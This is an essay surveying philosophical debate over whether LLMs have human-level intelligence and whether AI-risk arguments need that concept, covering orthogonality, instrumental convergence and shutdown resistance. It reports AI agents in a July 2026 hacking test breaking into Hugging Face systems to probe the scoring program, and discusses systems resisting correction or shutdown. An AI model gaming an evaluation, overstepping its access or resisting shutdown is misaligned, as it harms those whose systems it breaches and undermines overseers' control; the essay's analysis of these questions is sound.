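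Chen and colleagues use an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting whatever would best account for the facts, as a doctor does when diagnosing measles from a rash and a fever. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a report on Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers, quotes their reasoning that we judge whether other people understand by how they talk, act and solve problems, without looking inside their heads. No single test settles the matter, but the evidence adds up, and Chen and colleagues think we should judge machines the same way.

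Chen and colleagues sorted the evidence into three levels, which Erika Johnson describes in an article for the University of California. The lowest is ordinary literacy and conversation, which includes GPT-4.5's result. The next is expert work, such as earning gold-medal scores at mathematical olympiads and solving PhD-level problems in several subjects. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. They said the best models had reached the first two levels, and that few people ever reach the third.

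In much of the comment, Chen and colleagues reject requirements for general intelligence that critics might add. It doesn't require perfection, they argue, since people have false memories and biases. It doesn't require a body that moves, since Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. A system doesn't need to set its own goals either, and they compare an LLM to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. Slow learning doesn't count against the result, because a chess master who took ten years to reach a given standard is as good as one who took a year.

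Hawking grew up using his body, so his case shows that an intelligent being can lose most of its movement, not that it could have become intelligent without ever having any. In a comment on the Daily Nous report, the philosopher Daniel Story pointed out that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, then accuse their critics of bias towards humans for requiring motor skills. If guiding one's hands around a kitchen is a cognitive task, the definition includes it. Chen and colleagues can reply that a system needs to do only "almost all" such tasks, but then somebody has to decide which ones it need not do.

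Commenters on *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, had a similar argument about goals. One said that a general intelligence must be able to decide for itself what is worth doing when nobody has given it a task, and that a machine that waits for instructions relies on its user for this. Another replied that companies don't want their models to form goals, because unpredictable goals would be a safety risk, and that researchers have built experimental agents that set their own. If so, the lack of goals in today's products may not be a limit of the technology, but it still counts against the claim that those products already have general intelligence.

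### How the answer came about

Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, objected that Chen and colleagues leave out relevant evidence. In comments on both blogs, he used the look-up table to argue that no amount of good output is itself intelligence. When a person answers sensibly, he said, we call them intelligent partly because we know that a human brain produced the answer. He compared this to buying fruit, where a glance is enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree. But if a shopper learns that a large team has spent years making objects that look like apples, a glance is no longer enough. The shopper is responding to new information, not showing prejudice against artificial apples.

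Maudlin's point is sound. Convincing conversation is weak evidence of intelligence if unintelligent programs can often produce it too, just as passing an exam is weak evidence if machines can pass it by using shortcuts. A rarer achievement can be strong evidence even if most intelligent systems would fail at it. Suppose intelligent systems solve a certain unsolved problem 20% of the time and unintelligent imitators solve it 1% of the time. A solution would make the odds that the system is intelligent 20 times higher.

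Maudlin's objection is therefore strong against the Turing test and weaker against the upper levels of Chen and colleagues' evidence. The models were trained on human writing, so they had a great deal of conversation to copy, but they could not have copied a proof that nobody had written. Maudlin would count a silicon alien's good answers as better evidence because the alien would have evolved. A new proof has some of the same advantage, since copying is an unlikely explanation in both cases.

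Maudlin went further. When another commenter asked whether any performance could convince him by itself, he said "No, of course not." He also wrote that LLMs prove that an unintelligent system can produce mostly good answers without being larger than the universe. This assumes that LLMs are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute. His standard is that a machine must produce its answers in a way suitably similar to ours, but he admits that we don't know how we produce ours. Until somebody finds out, we can't use his standard to tell whether an LLM is intelligent.

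The way a system learned can also affect its answers. Brian Leiter, the legal philosopher who runs the blog, wrote that LLMs decide cases more like law students than like judges. Judges, he argued, are sometimes moved by policy or politics but give only legal reasons in their written opinions. A model that learns from the opinions is not exposed to those other motives. A commenter replied that this shows ignorance, not a lack of intelligence. That seems right, since a clever student with the same reading list would make the same mistake.

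### Does human-level intelligence exist?

Chen and colleagues mention the view that general intelligence does not exist, even in humans. They call it coherent and interesting, but set it aside as "too disconnected from most AI discourse". The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, also commenting on Daily Nous, thought this was the most important step in the argument.

Chen and colleagues give a poor reason for setting aside the view that general intelligence doesn't exist. Yann LeCun had started a public argument only two months earlier by calling general intelligence "complete BS". The view also matters to their conclusion, because they infer from a long list of things LLMs can do that LLMs share with people a property called general intelligence. If LeCun and the pluralists are right, that inference fails even if the list is accurate in every detail, because there is no such property.

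Easwaran suspects that people who talk about general intelligence illegitimately combine whatever humans have with the generality of Turing's idealised computers. Turing's kind of generality has a precise meaning, but it doesn't imply that anything is universally intelligent. Easwaran accepts that people are more general than thermostats or bacteria. But he thinks that some animals, and some artificial systems such as corporations, Wikipedia and certain neural networks, differ so much from people that neither is "more general".

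This criticism has more force against Demis Hassabis, who appealed to Turing's universal machines, than against Chen and colleagues, who required only that a machine do the tasks humans can do. Chen and colleagues could give up the word "intelligence" and still say that LLMs perform most of those tasks to a human standard. But they couldn't then say, as they do, that humans are "no longer alone in the space of general intelligence", because that is true only if such a space exists.

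The philosopher of science P. D. Magnus makes the reification charge directly in *Turing cycles*. He says the history of intelligence testing shows how tempting it is to treat intelligence as one sort of thing. In his view, human-level intelligence is a "complicated grab bag of abilities", so the answer to the question in Nature is yes in one sense and no in another. He also complains that Chen and colleagues slide from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term that makes readers think of the androids in Star Wars and Star Trek.

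A mixed collection can still be a useful category. Games are one, as the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein pointed out, yet people rarely have trouble recognising a game. Chen and colleagues rely on this when they say that there are clear cases of general intelligence but no exact boundary. Things unlike the clear cases are harder to classify. A commenter on Leiter Reports imagined aliens whose favourite pastime is staring at a rock. They do it for fun, as people play games, but it involves no choices or strategy, and further observation wouldn't settle whether it is a game. LLMs may be in the same position, with expert knowledge of many subjects but no goals of their own and little ability to learn from experience. If so, the headline's claim that "The evidence is clear" is too strong, however good the evidence about each ability is.

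### Real thinking and stage magic

The philosopher Edward Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, first objects to Chen and colleagues' definition of intelligence. If "cognitive" tasks are those that need intelligence, the definition is circular. He says it is also too broad, like defining gold as a yellow metal. Pyrite, or fool's gold, fits that definition too, so a miner can't use it to prove that he has found gold. Likewise, a perfect imitation of intelligence would satisfy Chen and colleagues' definition, so they can't use it to show that an LLM is more than an imitation.

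Feser defines intelligence as the connected abilities to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason logically from one proposition to another. Skill at mathematics or language follows from these abilities but isn't the same thing. He says this explains why young children and people with brain damage can be intelligent without those skills. But as a reader of his post noted, immaturity and brain damage can also stop people reasoning logically. These cases therefore don't separate his definition from the one he criticises. His definition also doesn't rule out intelligent machines, so he needs a further argument to do that.

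Feser also compares AI to stage magic. Penn and Teller produce the appearance of magic by sleight of hand. However well they do it, he says, nobody needs to weigh evidence about whether the magic is real, because sleight of hand can't produce real magic. He argues that computers likewise respond only to the physical form of symbols and never to their meaning. The word "love" usually goes with the idea of love, so a program that uses the word skilfully will often seem to understand the idea. Better programs will seem to understand it more often, but Feser thinks they will still produce only the appearance of understanding.

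Sleight of hand can't be real magic because magic, by definition, would need something beyond ordinary physical causes. The definition of thinking has no such requirement. Neurons respond to voltages and chemicals, not to meanings, so if computers can't think because their parts don't respond to meanings, it seems that brains can't either. Feser avoids this conclusion because he holds that the human intellect is not physical, but a reader who believes that brains do the thinking has no reason to accept the comparison between computers and sleight of hand. A simulated storm makes nobody wet, but for some activities a good enough imitation is also the real thing. For example, a program that simulates a mathematician writing a valid proof has written a valid proof.

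Two readers asked Feser whether his argument rules out any behaviour. It doesn't seem to. He writes that better programs will produce more convincing imitations, and he gives no limit to this improvement. On his view, a machine could beat every scientist at science and still have no intelligence. His argument therefore disputes the forecast's use of the word "intelligence", but gives no reason to doubt that machines will outperform people.

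### What "superhuman" leaves out

In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, Shannon Vallor is concerned more with how comparing machines to humans affects the idea of being human than with whether the machines are intelligent. Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, describes an exchange at a conference in September 2023 with Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who warns that people may lose control of "superhuman" systems. She asked him how a machine without empathy, moral intelligence or the ability to reflect on itself could become superhuman just by solving problems faster. Before she had finished, he asked whether she thought her brain was not a machine.

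Bengio defines superhuman AI as AI that "outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks". Vallor objects that this works as a definition of "more than human" only if being human consists of completing tasks. Some intelligent behaviour, such as playing with a child, doesn't fit that description. She says a parent who looks for the most efficient way to play is "doing it wrong". People also don't normally call something superhuman because it beats them by one measure, as cheetahs and aeroplanes do in speed. Superman is superhuman because he has human qualities, including grief, doubt and love, as well as greater powers.

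The objection identifies a real assumption in the argument. Someone who moves from "outperforms humans at a vast array of tasks" to "exceeds human intelligence" assumes that intelligence is task performance, and many people would not accept that if they noticed it. OpenAI's definition of AGI narrows the tasks further, to "economically valuable work", which leaves out the parent and child.

Vallor's argument is weaker as a criticism of Bengio's forecast, because he could drop the word "superhuman" and still predict what he meant by it, that machines will outperform people at a vast array of tasks. Vallor accepts as much when she says that warnings about powerful, unreliable AI don't need the word. She also states as fact that each AI tool is "dark inside", without consciousness or feeling. Chatbots' ability to answer questions doesn't refute this claim, but she offers no evidence for it from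 the machines' internal workings.

### Looking inside

Interpretability researchers study how a neural network produces its output. If they could find concepts, plans or reasoning inside an LLM, they might settle whether it has a mind, which its behaviour alone does not. But they might also be repeating the mistake Spearman is accused of, treating a statistical pattern as a real thing.

Leif Weatherby, Tyler Shoemaker and Benjamin Recht make this accusation in *Reify This*, their essay in The Ideas Letter. Their main example is an Anthropic experiment on Claude. The researchers recorded the numbers inside the model as it processed text, then trained a second neural network, called a sparse autoencoder, to find recurring patterns in them. The essay calls this a modern form of factor analysis. Psychologists usually look for one factor or a few, but the autoencoder produced millions, called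 features. One feature became active whenever Claude processed a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge or its name in English, Chinese or Tagalog.

According to the essay, the researchers reified twice. They treated patterns in numbers as concepts, then asked Claude to name them by showing it the texts that made each feature most active. Psychologists at least had to interpret their own factors. The essay also cites labels from later experiments by other researchers, such as "numeric values and related words" for the sentence "Homer takes us on an epic journey". According to the essay, anyone who reads the texts behind the labels will find hundreds or thousands of sequences that make no sense for every clean example of a concept.

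The essay criticizes interpretability research, not forecasts about what AI will do. Even if every feature label were wrong, the model would still write the same programs and pass the same exams. But the criticism does apply to anyone who cites the features as proof that the model has a mind.

Two years earlier, *Position* (Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues, 2024) had criticised a similar inference. In 2023, researchers had reported that LLMs contain a map of the world, and the claim spread widely online as evidence that the models do more than mimic text. The researchers had found the map with a probe, a simple formula that they fitted to predict a place's latitude and longitude from the numbers inside the model when it processed the place's name. The predictions were good enough to draw a recognisable map.

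Altmeyer and colleagues showed that a probe can find a map in a network that has learned nothing. They took places in ten countries, and blurred each coordinate with random noise:

blurred coordinate = 0.5 × true coordinate + 0.5 × noise

They mixed the blurred coordinates with other facts about the places and many columns of random numbers, then passed everything through a small, untrained neural network. A probe on the network's internal numbers then placed new locations roughly where they belonged. The network had no knowledge of geography. It had only scrambled the coordinates with the rest of its input, and the probe recovered them.

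In another example, they applied principal component analysis to interest rates on American government bonds. The first two components closely followed the average level of the rates and the gap between long-term and short-term rates. Economists use both to judge the state of the economy, but nobody would say that the method understands economics.

The map experiment matches the LLM less closely than it appears to. Altmeyer and colleagues gave their network blurred coordinates, whereas the LLM received only names, and a name like "Paris" doesn't contain the city's latitude. The LLM must have learned where places are during training, at least in the sense of storing information from which a probe could recover their locations. Altmeyer and colleagues accept something like this, but they find it unsurprising because the training text probably included coordinates or other facts correlated with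 them. They also say they object only to people citing the results as signs of AGI, not to interpretability methods themselves.

Their examples do show that a successful probe is weak evidence of thought, because a system can contain information it never uses. A wall calendar, for example, contains information about the phases of the moon but does nothing with that information.

### Changing the inside

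Researchers can test whether a model uses a piece of information by changing it and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. Anthropic's team did this with the bridge. They held the internal numbers associated with it constant, whatever text Claude was processing, and asked Claude what it was. Claude replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

The comparison with *g* fails here. Psychologists could never raise a child's *g* while leaving everything else alone, so they had to argue about causes from correlations. By turning up a feature, Anthropic's researchers showed experimentally that the pattern affects what Claude writes and that the effect has to do with bridges.

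The Golden Gate Bridge experiment doesn't show that every label in the dictionary of features is correct. Weatherby, Shoemaker and Recht call the bridge a cherry-picked example, and each of the other labels needs its own test. The bridge label also predicts only part of what happened. Someone who believed that the feature was Claude's concept of the bridge might expect the model to keep mentioning the bridge, but probably not to claim to be it. When researchers force a feature to an unusual value, they also put the network into a state it might never reach by itself, so the effect may show what the feature can do but not what it normally does.

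Other experiments support more specific claims. A commenter on Leiter Reports mentions research by Anthropic which suggests that Claude plans some of its text in advance. In the best-known example, from 2025, researchers asked the model to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". Before it began the second line, they found a feature for "rabbit" active inside it, and the line ended with that word. When they suppressed the feature, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they inserted "green" instead, the line ended in "green". If the model chose each word only when it reached it, these changes should not have altered the words leading up to the end of the line. People who call LLMs mere next-word predictors are right that the models produce output one word or part of a word at a time, but wrong if they infer that the models never plan further ahead.

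Interventions can show that a machine's workings are more sophisticated than people assumed, or less. Cameron Buckner, a philosopher who studies neural networks, recalled on Daily Nous that the developers of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, once switched off its ability to search through future moves. It still played like a skilled human, choosing moves by pattern recognition alone. This showed that AlphaGo did not win only by calculating ahead, and that its good moves were not proof of foresight.

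None of this settles whether the models understand anything, because the two sides disagree about what understanding is, not about what the experiment showed. If understanding bridges means having an internal state that responds to them in pictures and in several languages, and that affects what one says about them, then Claude has some understanding of bridges. Chen and colleagues take a similar view of knowledge of the world, which they think requires only the ability to predict what would happen if things were different. For Feser, the same experiment shows one set of meaningless numbers affecting another. The result does count against his picture of a program that follows the letters of a word, because the feature groups together pictures and words that share no letters. But no intervention on the numbers could persuade someone who holds that meaning must come from outside them.

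Consciousness is even harder to establish, because researchers don't know what behaviour would indicate it. A model's own statements provide almost no evidence, since it learned to talk about feelings from people who have them, and developers then train many models to say that they have none. A commenter on Leiter Reports mentions early attempts to build lie detectors for AI, which give some sign that models represent their denials of consciousness as lies. But the detectors are unreliable, and there is a more mundane explanation. Nearly everyone who has written "I" was conscious, so a system that learned from their writing might well class "I am not conscious" as false, whether or not it felt anything.

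It is also unclear what would be conscious. Another commenter asked whether the supposed mind belongs to the model, to one conversation with it or to all its conversations together. When GPT-4.5 played the introverted young person in the Turing test, interrogators encountered a character with opinions and a daily routine. The same network produced no such character without the instructions. If a feature inside the network had corresponded to shyness, researchers could have tested whether it made the character sound shy, but not whether anyone was shy.

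Anthropic's researchers acknowledge the gap. In May 2026, Chris Olah, a co-founder who leads the company's interpretability research, said at the Vatican launch of a papal letter on AI that his field keeps finding internal states in AI systems that "functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and unease". "Functionally" means that the states do the job those feelings do, for example by changing what the system says next, and researchers can test that by altering the states. On whether the system feels anything, Olah said, "I don't know what that means".

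## Do warnings about AI risk need more than claims about capabilities?

According to the capabilities reply, the danger lies in what AI systems can do, whatever they are. For example, we can test whether Claude can break into a computer network without knowing whether it feels anything. Much of this reply is right, but a warning about AI risk also needs a claim about what a system will do with its abilities. The best-known warnings base that claim on the system's goals, and "goal" is a psychological term.

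### Defining intelligence by its results

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier made an early version of the reification critique in *The Myth Of AI* (2014). He called AI a "fake thing" that adds a layer of religious thinking to technical problems such as recognising faces. His main example was machine translation, which relied on new examples taken every day without compensation from millions of human translators, although companies presented it as the work of a freestanding artificial mind. Lanier thought that people who dread a computer takeover and people who look forward to one have accepted the same myth.

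Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, replied that his main concern was how well machines would make decisions, not whether they would become conscious. Lanier's account of the translators doesn't answer this concern, because a machine could learn everything it knows from unpaid people and still make decisions that harm them. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell asks readers to plan for machines that "far exceed the human capacity for decision making in the real world". He still held this position in August 2026, when Air Mail's *the view from here* reported his view that the biggest challenge is how people have been thinking about the machines, not what the machines think of people.

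The philosopher Nick Bostrom also defines intelligence by results. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he uses the word for "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", because those skills are what matter for working out what a system would do. He allows that a very intelligent system might be so alien that it had nothing like beliefs or desires. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) defines a superintelligence as an intellect far better than people in nearly every field that matters.

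Yudkowsky (2016), in *Superintelligent*, a reference entry on the AI Alignment Forum, grades performance separately in each domain, from "subhuman" to "strongly superhuman" and "optimal". A superintelligence must reach one of the top two grades in every cognitive domain. He includes "optimal" because of games like noughts and crosses, where a competent person can always force a draw and no machine could do better. A definition like this requires a list of domains, but no weights or single score.

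The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio chaired, words its most serious warning in a similar way. It describes loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. Nobody would need a theory of intelligence to check whether this had happened.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares explain the choice most fully in *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say that they attach the label "intelligence" to capabilities, not to the internal processes that produce them. They compare this to a forest fire, which burns people whether or not they understand the chemistry. They add that a machine that did world-class research thousands of times faster than the best scientists would have an enormous effect on the world, even if critics were right that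 it was "not truly intelligent".

Yudkowsky and Soares don't always keep to this rule. In *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), they define superhuman AI as AI that is clearly better overall than the smartest people at solving problems, and that also has whatever "spark of generality" separates humans from chimpanzees. The spark is a supposed cause of capabilities, not a capability itself. Their evidence for it is that, over thirty years, humans won 77 Nobel Prizes in Chemistry and chimpanzees won none. This is good evidence of a difference, but not of a single cause. People 50,000 years ago had much the same brains as modern chemists but built no laboratories, so writing, schools and accumulated knowledge must explain much of the difference. Yudkowsky and Soares can delete the spark from their definition and keep the rest of their argument.

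### Prediction and steering

In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare intelligence to an engine. A rocket engine and a hamster's muscles have little in common inside, but both turn other kinds of energy into motion. Yudkowsky and Soares divide the work of intelligence into prediction (working out what will happen) and steering (bringing about one outcome rather than another). The stock market predicts short-term share prices better than almost anyone, and the chess program Stockfish steers games towards checkmate, though neither works like a brain.

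Anyone can score a prediction by comparing it with what happens, although the scoring rule matters. Suppose a machine thinks the chance of rain is 80%, and its reward is whatever probability it gave to the actual result. If it reports 80%, it can expect

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

If it reports 100%, it can expect 0.8, so the rule rewards exaggeration. (Yudkowsky and Soares give 0.64 for the honest report, which leaves out the second term, but the conclusion is the same.) Now suppose the reward is the logarithm of the probability. A machine that reports a probability *q* can expect

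0.8 ln *q* + 0.2 ln(1 − *q*)

This is −0.50 if *q* is 80%, −0.54 if it is 90%, and minus infinity if it is 100%, so the machine does best by reporting its actual estimate.

Logarithms also remove one difficulty in ranking systems. In the earlier comparison of systems A and B, splitting visual tasks into photographs and diagrams changed which system won. But the logarithm of the chance of a grey, wet day equals the logarithm of the chance of a grey day plus that of the chance of rain if the day is grey. A machine therefore gets the same total whether the examiner asks about cloud and rain together or one after the other. Scores for prediction are objective once the questions are chosen, but the examiner still has to choose them, and a system that predicts legal documents well may be bad at predicting where a dropped cup will land.

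Steering has no comparable standard, because skill at reaching a goal doesn't determine what the goal is. Generals on opposite sides of a war can be equally skilled. If a programmer reversed the sign of the chess program Stockfish's ratings of positions, the same search would favor losing moves. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that more data and computing power will tend to correct a machine's predictions but not its aims, since predictions can be checked against what happens and there is no similar check on aims.

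Bostrom's orthogonality thesis states the general idea that almost any final goal can in principle go with almost any degree of intelligence. He pictures intelligence and goals as two axes of a graph, which puts intelligence on a single scale. A pluralist can object to that picture and still accept the idea, which requires only that no collection of skills determines what a system uses them for. The thesis implies that a capable machine could have terrible goals, but not how likely such a machine is, and the argument for risk needs some estimate of that likelihood.

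### A concept as loose as strength

Some defenders of the forecasts would rather keep the word "intelligence" than define it away. In Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander answers the charge that his side believes in an abstract, Platonic essence of intelligence. He says that concepts are "bundles of useful correlations". Saying that the boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother means that he would beat her at lifting weights, wrestling, gripping things and so on. These claims are nearly always true or false together, so using one word for all of them saves time.

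Alexander also says that the word "strength" is not always useful for comparing people. Tyson might beat Arnold Schwarzenegger at boxing and lose to him at lifting weights. Anyone who insisted that one of them was objectively stronger would be "reifying the concept of 'strength' too hard". Similarly, people can say that Einstein was smarter than a toddler but not whether he was smarter than Beethoven. To show that different mental abilities are about as closely related as different measures of strength, Alexander compares two correlations. Scores on the verbal and mathematical parts of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, correlate at 0.72, and the grip strengths of a person's two hands correlate at 0.76.

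This is a good answer to anyone who thinks an abstraction is meaningless unless it names a thing, but it doesn't settle which of his examples a comparison between people and machines resembles. As long as AI systems lead in some important abilities and trail in others, the comparison is closer to Tyson and Schwarzenegger than to Tyson and the grandmother. The correlations also come from people, whose muscles and brains are built in much the same way. A forklift can raise two tonnes but can't open a jar. Most people would still call it stronger than a gymnast because they are thinking of lifting, and that definition is good enough for a warehouse manager choosing between them.

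Alexander bases his more ambitious claim on the "bitter lesson" of his title, a phrase from the computer scientist Richard Sutton. For decades, experts tried to build their knowledge of language or vision into AI, but programs that used more computing power and data did better. Alexander infers that a large enough neural network, well arranged and well trained, will become smarter than people in many ways at once, though perhaps not in every way. *contra alexander on the bitter lesson and iq*, a discussion on LessWrong, includes the objection that AI models combine several distinct functions, so the concept of intelligence has to be broken up when applied to them. The bitter lesson doesn't settle whether AI has a single underlying ability, because extra computing power could improve many skills with or without one.

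### The argument without the word "intelligence"

The case for catastrophic risk can do without the word altogether. It then has four premises:

1. AI systems will outperform people at tasks that confer power, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion and planning.
2. Some of these systems will act towards outcomes that people don't want.
3. People will be unable to correct or stop those systems reliably.
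4. Severe harm will follow.

A warning doesn't require certainty about any of these premises. Someone who thought each premise had a 50% chance of being true, given the ones before it, would put the chance of severe harm from this route at about 6%, which most people would consider alarming.

| Premise | Does it mention a mind? | Does it need a single scale? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Outperforming people | No | No, only a list of tasks |
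| 2. Unwanted outcomes | Not in these words, but its defenders speak of goals | No |
| 3. Failure of correction | No, though many versions assume that systems will resist | No |
| 4. Severe harm | No | No |

The first premise compares people and machines one task at a time, so the objections to ranking minds don't apply to it. Nor does it require machines to be better than people at every task. A system that could find flaws in software faster than any team of engineers would have a dangerous ability even if it was bad at other tasks. The claim that such abilities "confer power" is harder to defend. Prize-winning chemists don't run the world, and the people who do are rarely the best at research or planning. Their power comes from money, office, allies and the law. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the fate of chimpanzees depends on humans, not the other way round. But humans got into that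 position together, over thousands of years. So besides showing that a machine would score highly on a task, a forecaster has to explain how that skill would give it control of anything.

A computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, meets the second and third premises in a small way. It does what its victims don't want and can be very hard to remove, yet nobody thinks it has a mind. This supports the capabilities reply. But engineers usually get rid of worms in the end, because a worm doesn't notice what they are doing and adapt. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares fear systems that would, and they explain why a system would do so by saying that it has a goal, which the capabilities reply leaves out.

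Warnings about criminals or governments using AI avoid this difficulty, because a person supplies the goal.

### Can a machine have a goal?

One of the wishful mnemonics that Drew McDermott complained about was "GOAL". Critics suspect that warnings about AI also mistake a label for the thing it names. The writers they criticise are aware of this kind of mistake. Bostrom makes fun of people who say that a vending machine is taking a long time to think about their hot chocolate. He also avoids the word "drive", which the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro had used for aims that most advanced systems would share, because it suggests an inner urge. He points out that people have good reasons to file their tax returns without having a drive to do so.

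The philosopher Daniel Dennett offered a way to talk about a system's goals without looking for an inner urge. From 1971 onwards, he distinguished three ways of predicting what a chess computer will do. Someone who takes the physical stance calculates what the voltages in its circuits will do. Someone who takes the design stance reads the program. Someone who takes the intentional stance assumes that the computer wants to win and knows the rules, then works out the best move. The first method is too slow to be practical and the second isn't much better, but a good player can use the third in seconds. For Dennett, any system whose behaviour can be reliably predicted in this third way has beliefs and desires in the only sense that matters.

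John Searle, another philosopher, objected that this makes nearly everything mental. Water flowing downhill, for example, behaves as if it wanted to reach the bottom and were cleverly looking for the easiest way. That description is a figure of speech, and anyone who takes it literally has reified it.

Describing a system as having goals is justified when it predicts detours that a simpler description would miss, whether or not the system has feelings. Water never climbs a ridge to reach a deeper valley on the other side, so slope and gravity predict its course, and saying that it wants to go somewhere adds nothing. Stockfish, however, will give up its queen if that leads to checkmate six moves later. An observer who knows only that it plays to win can predict the sacrifice, while one who knows only that it usually keeps its pieces will get the move wrong.

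In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into the systems of the model-sharing website Hugging Face. METR investigators described the agents' conduct in terms of motive, and judged that they attacked more to learn how the test's scoring program worked than to steal the answers. This description implies that such agents would go after the scoring program even if the answers were easier to reach. An experimenter could test that prediction without asking whether the agents wanted anything.

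Goals in this thin sense don't justify everything that writers on AI risk infer from them. Yudkowsky and Soares cite a theorem by John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, which implies roughly that anything that pursues some outcomes over others either is inefficient or behaves as if it had a utility function. A utility function assigns a number to every outcome and so fixes how its owner would trade one outcome against another. But utility functions are easy to find. Even a rock perfectly maximises one that assigns 1 to whatever the rock actually does and 0 to everything else. Describing something as maximising utility is informative only if the function is fairly simple and stays the same in new situations, and the theorem doesn't imply that an AI system's function will meet those conditions.

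Inferring that a system with a goal will resist correction requires even more. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that systems with very different final goals will pursue many of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on, because these help with almost any goal. Suppose a Go program wins 90% of the games it finishes, and there is a 10% chance that somebody will turn it off before a game ends. On average it would win 81% of its games, or 90% if it prevented the shutdown. A program that compared these figures would prevent the shutdown.

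AlphaGo played Go better than any human, but it did not resist being turned off. It could only compare moves on the board, and none of those moves could prevent a shutdown. To resist, a system has to represent the possibility of being turned off, have some means of preventing it, and choose among all its possible actions by their effect on one outcome. LLM agents partly meet the first two conditions, since their training data describes computers being turned off and they can operate a computer. It is much less certain that they meet the third. An ideal agent in a mathematical model meets it by definition. Assuming that an actual program does too is reification in the strict sense, because the conclusion depends on a property that the model has and the program may lack.

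Yudkowsky and Soares argue that powerful AI systems will probably pursue goals stubbornly because stubbornness is useful for a wide range of tasks. Even a system built only to predict would have to run experiments, and if it found halfway through that it needed stronger magnets, it would have to change its plans and get some. Training that rewards success should therefore favour persistence. This seems right, but an accountant who won't give up on a difficult tax return may still go home when the office closes. Persistence within a task doesn't imply that a system will fight to continue the task, or that it will care about the same outcome tomorrow.

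The second premise, in the form that the warnings usually need, is therefore a claim about a disposition rather than a capability. It concerns how consistently a system will pursue an outcome, for how long, and against how much opposition, including from its owners. A surgeon, for example, is able to kill a patient but has no tendency to do so. The capabilities reply is right that the argument needs no view about consciousness or the nature of intelligence, but wrong if it implies that evidence about capabilities is enough. Researchers would have to measure dispositions separately, which is harder because a system might behave differently when the stakes are real.

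### Would a superintelligence know better?

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued in 2021 that the standard argument for risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. Bostrom defines superintelligence as doing better than people in virtually all domains of interest, while the orthogonality thesis is about what Müller and Cannon call instrumental intelligence, or skill at reaching whatever goal one has. They argue that ethics is a domain of interest, so a superintelligence would reason about right and wrong better than people do. It would see that killing everyone for a trivial goal is wrong, and would change the goal. On this view, a machine that turns the world into paperclips, a standard example in the field, would be too narrow to count as superintelligent.

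The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström replied in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) that instrumental intelligence is enough for the argument. Suppose something prompts the paperclip machine to ask whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. Because it hasn't changed its goal yet, it will judge what is "better" by the number of paperclips, and by that standard keeping its goal will nearly always be better. Häggström allows exceptions. If a more powerful machine offered to maintain 10¹⁷ paperclips in exchange for a change of goal, and threatened to destroy every paperclip it found if refused, the paperclip machine would accept.

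Müller and Cannon also object that writers on AI risk arbitrarily decide which thoughts a machine can have. In their example, a superintelligent Go player thinks of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, but never thinks that killing all humans has negative utility. Häggström answers that the machine could consider the second thought, which he compares to the statement that the moon is made of green cheese. But if "negative utility" means losing games of Go, the thought is false whenever the killing wouldn't affect the number of wins, and a more intelligent machine should be better at rejecting false statements.

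This argument works only if right and wrong are relative to the machine's goal. If some moral facts hold for everybody, a superintelligence might discover them. Häggström accepts that this possibility leaves some issues unsettled, though he doesn't think it defeats the argument. The system would also have to be moved by what it discovered. Bostrom points out that even if a fully rational being had to act on moral facts, a system could be excellent at planning and lack whatever else full rationality requires. People often recognize that something is wrong and do it anyway. A good confidence trickster's skill includes knowing exactly what his victims would consider a betrayal.

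Müller and Cannon's criticism is fair to the argument in the form Bostrom's definition encourages. The four-premise version avoids the criticism by not using the word "intelligence". It also exposes a problem with the popular reassurance that anything so much cleverer than us would surely be wise. Unlike the four-premise version, that reassurance depends on intelligence being a single thing that includes skill at chemistry, skill at persuasion and concern for other people.

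### Does the worry come from intelligence realism?

Oldenburg and colleagues trace the disagreement about risk to the disagreement about intelligence. In their account, realists expect a universal capacity to grow past the human level and coherent goals to develop along with it, so they worry about superintelligence and look for one general solution. Pluralists see many kinds of system in many settings, and worry about biased software in the courts, lost jobs and misinformation.

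The two camps are recognisable, but neither worry follows from the corresponding view of intelligence. None of the four premises includes the claim that intelligence is a universal capacity. Häggström, who defends the argument for catastrophe, writes in a footnote that intelligence is "a multidimensional phenomenon", and that to increase it is to increase it along at least one dimension without reducing it on any other. A pluralist could accept this standard of dominance. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject linear models of intelligence, yet they repeat Susan Schneider's warning that uneven systems may catch people off guard. Nor does a realist have to fear AI. A realist might think that human-level machines are a century away, or might agree with Müller and Cannon that a higher intelligence would have better morals.

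Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge that many researchers recognise both kinds of risk and that the boundaries aren't clear-cut. They also suggest that a pluralist who finds the word "intelligence" empty could study other properties, such as how dangerous a system is to other agents. This is close to what the capabilities reply proposes.

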